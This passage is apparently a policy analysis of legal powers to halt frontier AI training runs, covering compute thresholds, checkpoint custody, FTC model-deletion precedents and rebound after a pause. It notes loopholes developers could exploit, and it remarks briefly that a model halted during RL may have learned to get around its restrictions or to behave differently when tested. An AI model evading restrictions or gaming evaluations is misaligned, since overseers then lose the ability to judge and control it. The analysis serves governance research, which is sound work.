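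The definition of a frontier developer makes little difference by itself for the leading companies, because a company that has already trained one frontier model meets it whatever happens to its next run. The dispute would be about whether the new checkpoint is a frontier model.

SB 53 handles this better because its definition of a frontier developer, though similar, also covers compute the developer intends to use. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed that threshold. MIRI's Article IV asks for an estimate of total FLOP before a run starts. All three can therefore take account of a run's planned size.

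The gap in the FRONTIER Act closes quickly if the run is still going. A developer with 100,000 H100s whose run had reached $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations would cross the threshold in about three more days (at 40% of peak speed, as before). The Secretary could wait for that unless the danger was too urgent.

If the run has already stopped, the gap lasts longer. The bill adds fine-tuning, RL and other substantial modifications to the total, but a halted model could be finished without reaching the threshold:

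| Further work on the halted model | Total compute | Above $10^{26}$? |
|---|---|---|
| None, or averaging checkpoints | $9.0 \times 10^{25}$ | No |
| Cooldown, 5% of the compute spent | $9.45 \times 10^{25}$ | No |
| Cooldown, 10% | $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ | No |
| Cooldown as long as K2's, 12.5% | $1.01 \times 10^{26}$ | Yes |

By arithmetic, the developer would still have $5.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for fine-tuning and RL after a 5% cooldown. The result could be a competent agent that the Act doesn't cover, because the earlier estimate for removing the noise in a long run was only 1% to 5% of the run's compute. On the literal reading, a developer could also plan to stop just below the threshold.

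The Under Secretary of Commerce could not fix this by regulation, since the bill lets the office raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Better training methods will also let developers get more capability out of runs below $10^{26}$.

Even above the threshold, a checkpoint that has never left storage might not qualify as a foundation model, because the definition requires that the model be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The government could argue that training a model for sale is already a use in commerce, and US courts often interpret that phrase broadly.

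The bill covers modified versions of a model better than unfinished ones. Unless an order provides otherwise, the order extends to any model made by changing the named model's weights, including through fine-tuning, RL or merging with another model. This would probably include an average of the named checkpoint with others from the same run, or a copy given a learning-rate cooldown. If an unfinished model needs only a little more work to be useful, the developer couldn't escape the order by doing that work.

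But the rule covers what comes after the named checkpoint, and a run also saves checkpoints before it. If an order names only the model saved at step 600,000, the developer could argue that the step 595,000 checkpoint isn't a modified version of it. Restarting from there would repeat less than 1% of the work. The Secretary can avoid this by naming the run and all its checkpoints, or by amending the order, although some early checkpoints may have used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.

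The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold by the cost of compute instead of a count of operations. It covers systems whose development used compute worth more than \$100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. Our example run of $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would take about 63 million H100-hours, so it would qualify at any price above roughly \$1.60 per H100-hour. Because the threshold depends on current prices, a stored checkpoint that qualifies now could stop qualifying as computing gets cheaper.

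The bigger obstacle in that bill is its definition of a covered company. The company must make "such technology" available to third parties and have earned at least \$500 million from it in the previous calendar year. On a strict reading, each model has to meet these tests, so the bill excludes every unfinished model, which has no customers or revenue. On a looser reading, a company qualifies through its existing products, and the order can reach any of its systems that cost enough to develop. The bill's reference to "a covered technology of such covered entity" gives the looser reading some support. The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, so the department could probably clarify the point without a new law.

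LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that also covers systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so the same question arises about a run that stops short. A run halted at $9 \times 10^{25}$ would be below that threshold but 90 times MIRI's proposed limit of $10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities. They note that some near-frontier models in 2025 were only slightly above it, including DeepSeek-R1 at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

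The Sanders bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do. According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, part of the definition covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level or better capabilities across a broad range of tasks. This suits unfinished models better than a compute threshold does. A court could reasonably conclude that a checkpoint is easily modified if it would reach that level after a short cooldown and light fine-tuning, but this would be harder to conclude about a checkpoint that needs months of RL. Proving either would require a test that produces a finished copy of the model.

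### Who keeps the checkpoints

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act doesn't provide for the custody of weights, so the developer would keep them. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storing a model, but storage isn't among the activities the Secretary can suspend. A checkpoint that might be stolen could therefore count as a catastrophic risk, yet the Secretary would have no direct power to remove it.

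The Secretary could still pressure the developer, because the bill allows restrictions that depend on specified safeguards or security measures. For example, an order could suspend all internal use until the developer secures the checkpoints. The order would also bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly works with the developer on the suspended activity, so the developer could not easily evade it by transferring the files to another company. Each violation could cost up to \$10 million a day.

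The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system has behaved). It doesn't mention the optimizer state, so the company could perhaps delete that. But resuming training from the weights alone is feasible, so keeping them preserves most of the ability to continue. The Secretary would check compliance through audits, inspections or other forensic review, and could fine a company up to \$20 million a day for disobeying.

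Under Article IV, the international agency could demand checkpoints of the runs it monitors, including the final model, but the text doesn't require the developer to give up its own copies. This power covers runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, but the clause on halting an illegally large run doesn't mention checkpoints. The agency would therefore have a clearer right to a copy of a small, lawful model than of a halted frontier model. That looks like an oversight, since the larger checkpoint is more dangerous.

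S. 2938 would give the US Department of Energy access to weights, code and training data on request, according to LegisLetter. Article 92 of the EU AI Act similarly lets the Commission examine a model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, without taking the model away.

The reported remedy in Anthropic's draft is suspension, and published accounts don't describe any court power to destroy a model or its data. The Sanders bill would go furthest. According to Tom's Guide, the department it creates could order a dangerous system modified or "rendered inoperative", and companies that break the law could forfeit related assets and intellectual property. Rendering a stored checkpoint inoperative would presumably mean deleting it, though the phrase fits a running system better.

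### How an order ends

The FRONTIER Act has the shortest and most precise time limits. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination of risk, and the order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days. If the Secretary issued it on the last day of the provisional order, the two together would last 135 days.

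Renewing the order would require a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk, based on the facts at the time. The Secretary would also have to rescind the order if resuming development would no longer present such a risk, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's application to rescind it. Both rules make it important to have good evidence about the halted model. A developer could cite weak test results from a raw checkpoint, and an official who didn't know how much a cooldown and fine-tuning might improve it could let the order lapse too early.

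The developer would still have its files when the order lapsed, and with 100,000 H100s it could resume the earlier example run at 60% and finish it in 12 days. Unless the Secretary kept renewing the order, it would only delay the model.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for a stop order and doesn't require that an order be lifted once the danger has passed. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

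Under Article IV, a pause lasts until the agency considers it safe to continue. A newly reported run is approved by default if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, but a run halted for exceeding the limit needs explicit approval to resume. The Sanders bill would end its pause once a new federal regulator is operating and has rules and a process for reviewing models, so the pause's length would depend on how fast the government could put these in place. The permanent ban on superintelligence would remain.

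The FRONTIER Act would also restrict other ways of stopping a model. Section 8 would be the only legal way for officials, explicitly including the president, to act because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one in June 2026 would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk. The government might still try to justify export controls on another ground.

### The texts compared

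The answers for partly trained models are often interpretations, because few of these texts address such models directly.

| Text | Reaches a run in progress? | Covers a partly trained model? | Who holds the checkpoints? | What ends the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article IV and Scher and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if it exceeds the limits; the plan also counts | Developer; the agency can demand copies from monitored runs | The agency's approval |
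| FRONTIER Act | Yes, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Disputed below $10^{26}$ operations | Developer | Lapse after 45 or 90 days, unless renewed; rescission |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Perhaps, but only after an incident | Probably not, on a strict reading | Developer, which must preserve the weights | No end date; appeal possible |
| Anthropic's draft | Unclear | Unclear | No reported transfer or destruction | Unclear |
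| Sanders bill | Yes, for advanced development | Yes, if it can easily be modified into superintelligence | Developer, unless the department disables or seizes it | The pause ends when a regulator and rules are in place; the ban is permanent |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | No explicit power | Mostly not before it reaches the market | Provider; the Commission can get access | No fixed period |
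| US order of June 2026 | No | No, it concerned two finished models | Anthropic | The government lifted it after 18 days |

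## What a stop order would have to assume

Most existing and proposed powers to stop a training run would leave its checkpoints with the developer. An authority could instead move them into outside custody, let the developer finish and use the model under conditions, or order their destruction. The case for each option depends on how useful an unfinished model is. Few sources on these options discuss unfinished models, so most of the arguments here about halted runs are inferences from the training experiments and legal texts.

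### Sealing the checkpoints with the developer

The developer could seal the files by encrypting them, logging all access and doing nothing more with them, much as OpenAI did with the research prototype from the Hugging Face break-in. Sealing is quick to order and easy to undo, which matters because Barnett and colleagues say that the design of a halt must consider whether governments can reverse it once safety is assured. It also preserves the model for an inspector.

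Sealing the checkpoints assumes that they are of little use without further work that others would notice. This is reasonable if the model needs a long cooldown or months of RL, since both take a large cluster. It fails if an average of recent checkpoints is already a good model, because the developer holds both the files and the key and could copy the checkpoints without leaving a mark on the originals, then average them on an ordinary computer.

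One reply is that a company gains little from a model it can't sell or give to its staff, and doing either is hard to hide. This argument is somewhat convincing for a company that wants revenue, but not very convincing for a thief or a small team doing research in secret. Splitting the key so that the developer and the authority must both agree to open the files would help if no unencrypted copies exist elsewhere.

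### Moving them into outside custody

A regulator or treaty agency could hold the checkpoint files while the developer deletes its own copies. This makes most sense if the checkpoint is valuable both as a model and as a starting point, because the developer would then need the custodian's permission to average checkpoints, cool down the learning rate or resume training. The files are easy to move, since even a resumable checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is only about 14 TB.

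The main objection is that a store of halted frontier models would attract thieves, and rival governments would not trust each other with it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already reflects some of this distrust. Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of a training facility, and countries get no access to models they didn't train unless the owner allows it. A custodian could partly answer this objection by holding files that only the developer can decrypt, so neither could use the model alone.

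Taking custody of a checkpoint doesn't rule out other copies. The K2 developers, for example, routinely copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. Under Scher and colleagues' rule for chips, a broken or surplus chip counts as working until the agency has certified its destruction. An order could likewise treat every checkpoint in the developer's storage logs as still existing until someone accounts for it.

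If the checkpoint turns out to be worth little, the authority will have spent a lot guarding it for nothing. The authority might also owe compensation. Scher and colleagues note that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays for it. They were discussing AI chips, but a developer could make the same argument about weights.

### Letting the developer finish the model

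An authority could let the developer cool the model down, fine-tune it and use it, with limits on data, compute and users. The developer has already used most of the compute, a finished model is easier to test, and the prospect of some revenue would give the developer a reason to cooperate. The draft agreement leaves room for this because the agency could authorise exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities it considers safe, even above the usual training limit. Barnett and colleagues give their highest rating for technological readiness to structured access, meaning controlled access for a limited set of users.

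This option assumes that the danger lay in the remaining training. If the checkpoint already has a dangerous skill, or could easily gain one, the authority would be helping to complete the model it wanted to stop. It would then have to control how people use the model as well as how developers train it, and Scher and colleagues expect controls on use to be more invasive. Models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes, would make such use safer, but Barnett and colleagues give both technologies their lowest readiness rating.

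Letting developers finish also rewards them for starting large runs. *Position* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies that train on data they had no right to use. If they can keep the model after paying a manageable penalty, breaking the rules becomes a rational strategy. An authority could limit this incentive by offering these terms only for runs that were lawful when they began, and by testing the model before permitting each further step.

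### Destroying the checkpoints

*Position* concludes that the remedy has to extend to the model itself. Destroying a halted run's checkpoint makes most sense if the checkpoint is both dangerous and valuable, and if the authority doubts that any seal or custodian would keep it secure.

There is a precedent in US consumer law. Since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to delete models built with data they obtained or used improperly, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that the agency should "deprive wrongdoers of technologies they build" by unlawfully collecting images of people's faces (Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*). Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, list five settlements up to December 2023. Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic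 Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* has more on the settlement with WW and Kurbo. Four of the five covered the following:

| Company | What it had to delete |
|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Algorithms or equations that came wholly or partly from Facebook users' data |
| Everalbum | Models and algorithms built wholly or partly with app users' biometric data, plus some of the data |
| WW and Kurbo | All work product resulting from the collection of children's personal information |
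| Rite Aid | Photos and videos used in its facial-recognition system, and any models derived from them |

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts, and 90 days to delete the affected models, along with any numerical descriptions of users' faces that those users hadn't consented to. The company could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, but had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why.

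The FTC relied mainly on Everalbum's own statements to check compliance. The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a compliance report after a year. The FTC could demand records on ten days' notice and interview any staff who agreed. The order would last 20 years, but it didn't require an outside expert to search the company's systems for remaining copies.

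The company, by then renamed Paravision, reported in 2022 that it had submitted the sworn statements on time. The FTC made the report public after an advocacy group asked it to, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Paravision also said in the report that it was still selling face recognition, now trained on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and purchased images, and that its technology was among the highest ranked in the world. Deleting the models evidently didn't remove the company's ability to build new ones.

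In a newer case, from March 2026, the dating site OkCupid settled FTC allegations that it had shared users' data despite its privacy promises (Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026)). Clarifai, an AI company, had received about three million of the site's photos in 2014. After the settlement, it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, and it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted any models trained on them. The FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether the models survive elsewhere, through licensing or as derived models.

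These cases are only a partial guide to stop orders. The FTC mostly wanted to keep companies from profiting from misused data, so a leftover copy was a problem but not a catastrophe. With a dangerous checkpoint, one hidden copy could defeat the order, so a sworn statement seems too weak a check. The draft agreement's supervised destruction of chips is a better model, although inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they can count physical chips.

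The FTC's wording, "in whole or in part", is more useful because it would probably cover every checkpoint trained on the data, as well as any average of them. A stop order could likewise cover all parameters that the run produced, which would close the FRONTIER Act's gap for earlier checkpoints.

The main objection to destroying checkpoints is that it can't be undone if the authority was wrong. Regulators do change their minds. The FTC restricted the AI services of a writing-tool company, Rytr, and later vacated the order (JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*). Rytr could then resume those services, but a developer can't recover a deleted checkpoint. Deleting checkpoints also removes the evidence that would show whether the halt was justified.

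One reply is that a developer who still has the data, code and chips can train the model again. For the earlier example run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, halted at 60%, repeating the lost work would take about 18 days on 100,000 H100s (arithmetic). But such a short delay also weakens the case for destruction. Destruction matters much more if the developer can't get the chips back.

The authority might try to remove only part of what a model has learned. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes a design that averages many small models, each trained on a different part of the data, so the developer can drop one of them. The developer would have to choose this design before the run. Dropping one model would also do little to reduce general capability, which doesn't come from any one part of the data.

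### Five assumptions at three stages

A stop order might rest on any of five assumptions about the halted model. The assessments below are inferences, and they depend on when training stops.

| Assumption | Early pretraining | Late pretraining | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfinished model is harmless | Roughly, compared with models already public | No, if someone can fine-tune it | No |
| It is as capable as its compute allows | No, it has seen too little text for its size | Roughly for loss, after averaging or a cooldown; not for skills from later stages | Uncertain |
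| Its raw test scores are its true level | No | No | Closer, but still a lower bound |
| Stopping computation stops improvement | No | No | No |
| The developer loses the whole investment | No, but it wastes the largest share | No | No |

A stop order would have to assume that the checkpoint left behind is harmless, but even an early checkpoint of a frontier run can be a substantial model. A tenth of a $10^{26}$ FLOP run is $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times the draft agreement's limit. Stopping Chinchilla at 10% wasted between 36% and 56% of the compute used by that point. If the same shares apply here, the checkpoint would match a model well planned for about $4$ to $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly the total training compute of DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues expect developers to have openly released many models of around this scale before any agreement takes effect, so one more may add little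 danger. However, training methods have improved since 2025, so a newer run gets more capability from the same compute and its checkpoint could add more danger.

By late pretraining, the assumption is unsafe. The base model may do little by itself, but light fine-tuning can turn it into a competent coding agent. During RL, the model is already taking actions, and it may have learned to get around its restrictions.

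For a late pretraining checkpoint, the compute spent is a fair guide to the loss the model can reach after weight averaging or a learning-rate cooldown. It overstates the model's abilities if the developer planned to add the best data at the end. It can also mislead when a run stops soon after RL begins, because almost all the compute went to pretraining, and a developer who knew the total in advance might have divided it differently between pretraining and RL.

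An official who relied on raw scores would underestimate a pretraining checkpoint, both because of the noise and because the model can't yet follow instructions. These problems are smaller for a model in RL, but it may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

**Stopping computation.** Averaging improves a noisy checkpoint with almost no computation. Scher and colleagues warn that new prompting methods, which leave the weights unchanged, could make an old model much better at some critical task, and their draft doesn't count prompting among the methods for creating frontier models. Prompting probably adds most when a model was halted in RL, because the model can already use tools. An order meant to freeze capability therefore has to restrict use of the checkpoint as well as training.

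A developer who keeps the checkpoints loses much less than the cost of the run. In the Chinchilla example, stopping halfway wasted 3% to 17% of the compute spent, or at most 8.5% of the planned budget. Stopping at 10% wasted a larger share of the compute spent, but at most 5.6% of the planned budget. The developer probably loses more through delay, because a model that would have led the market in March may be ordinary by September. It would lose nearly the whole investment only if the checkpoints were destroyed or taken into permanent custody, and even then it would keep its data, code and experience.

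### What developers would do if they expected an order

If a run can stop at any point with little loss, developers have less reason to resist or evade a stop order. But the order also achieves less, because the developer keeps nearly all the capability that training has already produced. An authority that wants to prevent a given level of capability would have to stop the run much earlier, or control what happens to the checkpoint.

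Expected orders could also change how developers train. Suppose an anytime schedule makes the final loss worse by $\delta$ if the run finishes, while a WSD run that stops without a cooldown is worse by $\Delta$. If the chance of a halt is $p$, the anytime schedule has the lower expected loss when

$$p > \frac{\delta}{\delta+\Delta}$$

In the stricter test by Meterez and colleagues, the constant-rate anytime schedule and cosine differed by at most about 0.005. The earlier estimate for a missing cooldown was about 0.05. On these figures, switching to the constant-rate schedule is worthwhile if the developer thinks the chance of a halt is above 9%. This threshold is rough because the two figures come from very different models.

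A developer could more easily keep using WSD and save enough checkpoints to average after a halt. If averaging removed 90% of the noise, $\Delta$ would fall to 0.005, and the chance of a halt would have to exceed 50% to justify switching. The flat part of a WSD run with averaging is almost the same as a constant-rate anytime schedule, and the developer can still do a cooldown if no order comes. Developers who expected a stop order would therefore probably keep more checkpoints before they gave up cooldowns. Ten sets of 16-bit weights for a trillion-parameter model take up 20 TB, which is a small expense for a frontier developer.

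Developers might also spread specialised data through the run, as Bansal and colleagues did with mathematics text. If many developers did this, a halt at any point would remove less capability.

All this assumes that developers expect to keep their checkpoints. If they expect to have to destroy them, extra copies are useless to a developer who obeys the order. Developers would also have more reason to finish quickly, split their work into shorter runs or hide copies. Some might release weights before an order arrives, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could then prevent people from using them.

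The threat of destroying the checkpoints may not be a strong deterrent either. The example run had used about 42 million H100-hours when it was halted, worth about \$84 million at an assumed price of \$2 an hour. Fines at the FRONTIER Act's maximum of \$10 million a day would exceed that in nine days. A large company may care less about losing the checkpoints than about losing the right to train.

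### Whether progress would rebound

A common objection to halts is that progress would speed up afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an undated post that uses GPT-4 as its reference point, measures an overhang by how much more capable the top developers could make their systems in a short time, if they chose to and the rules let them. It argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can catch up with where it would have been.

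It is uncertain whether progress would catch up after a pause. Developers could return to the level they would have reached without it, or continue at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts expects something in between. It considers a full catch-up unlikely because a pause interrupts several things that contribute to progress. Developers learn from each run, so a $10^{28}$ FLOP run should go better for a team that did a $10^{27}$ run a year earlier. Progress also brings in revenue, investment and talent, and better AI tools speed up research.

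Stored checkpoints add to an overhang, but probably not much. In the example, keeping them lets a developer with 100,000 H100s finish the run in 12 days instead of 29. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, starting a new run eventually takes less compute than finishing the old one. For a run halted after a fraction $f$, this happens after

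$$t = \frac{\ln\left(1/(1-f)\right)}{\ln 3}\ \text{years}$$

which is about five weeks for a run halted at 10%, ten months at 60% and two years at 90% (arithmetic). The formula assumes that research continues during the halt and that the new methods can't also speed up the old run. Some of them could, which would keep the checkpoint useful for longer. A ban on research, as in the draft agreement, would have the same effect.

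Chips and methods are likely to matter more than checkpoints in a long halt. If factories keep making AI chips, developers could start much larger runs as soon as the halt ends. The draft agreement would let its governing council cap annual chip production for this reason. A halt limited to one model builds up less unused computing capacity, but also slows progress less, because the developer can use its chips for other models, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

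An authority may find the end of a halt the easiest part to control. AI Impacts lists ways a limit could end suddenly, including an expiry date, a change of government policy and a court ruling. It recommends planning for what follows, such as safety audits of training runs or a gradually rising ceiling. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would lapse on a fixed date unless renewed, which is the kind of ending that worries AI Impacts. For a halted run, an authority could first permit a cooldown, then testing, then further training in limited steps.

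AI Impacts considers a sudden jump worse than steady progress, because time for safety work is most valuable when models are close to being dangerous. Scher and colleagues would accept a halt of decades if necessary. One condition they suggest for lifting it is a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems (making AI systems act as people intend). If a halt lasted until then, a sudden jump afterward would be less dangerous. An order that lapses after 90 days gives little time for that work, and the developer can resume from its last checkpoint as soon as the order ends.
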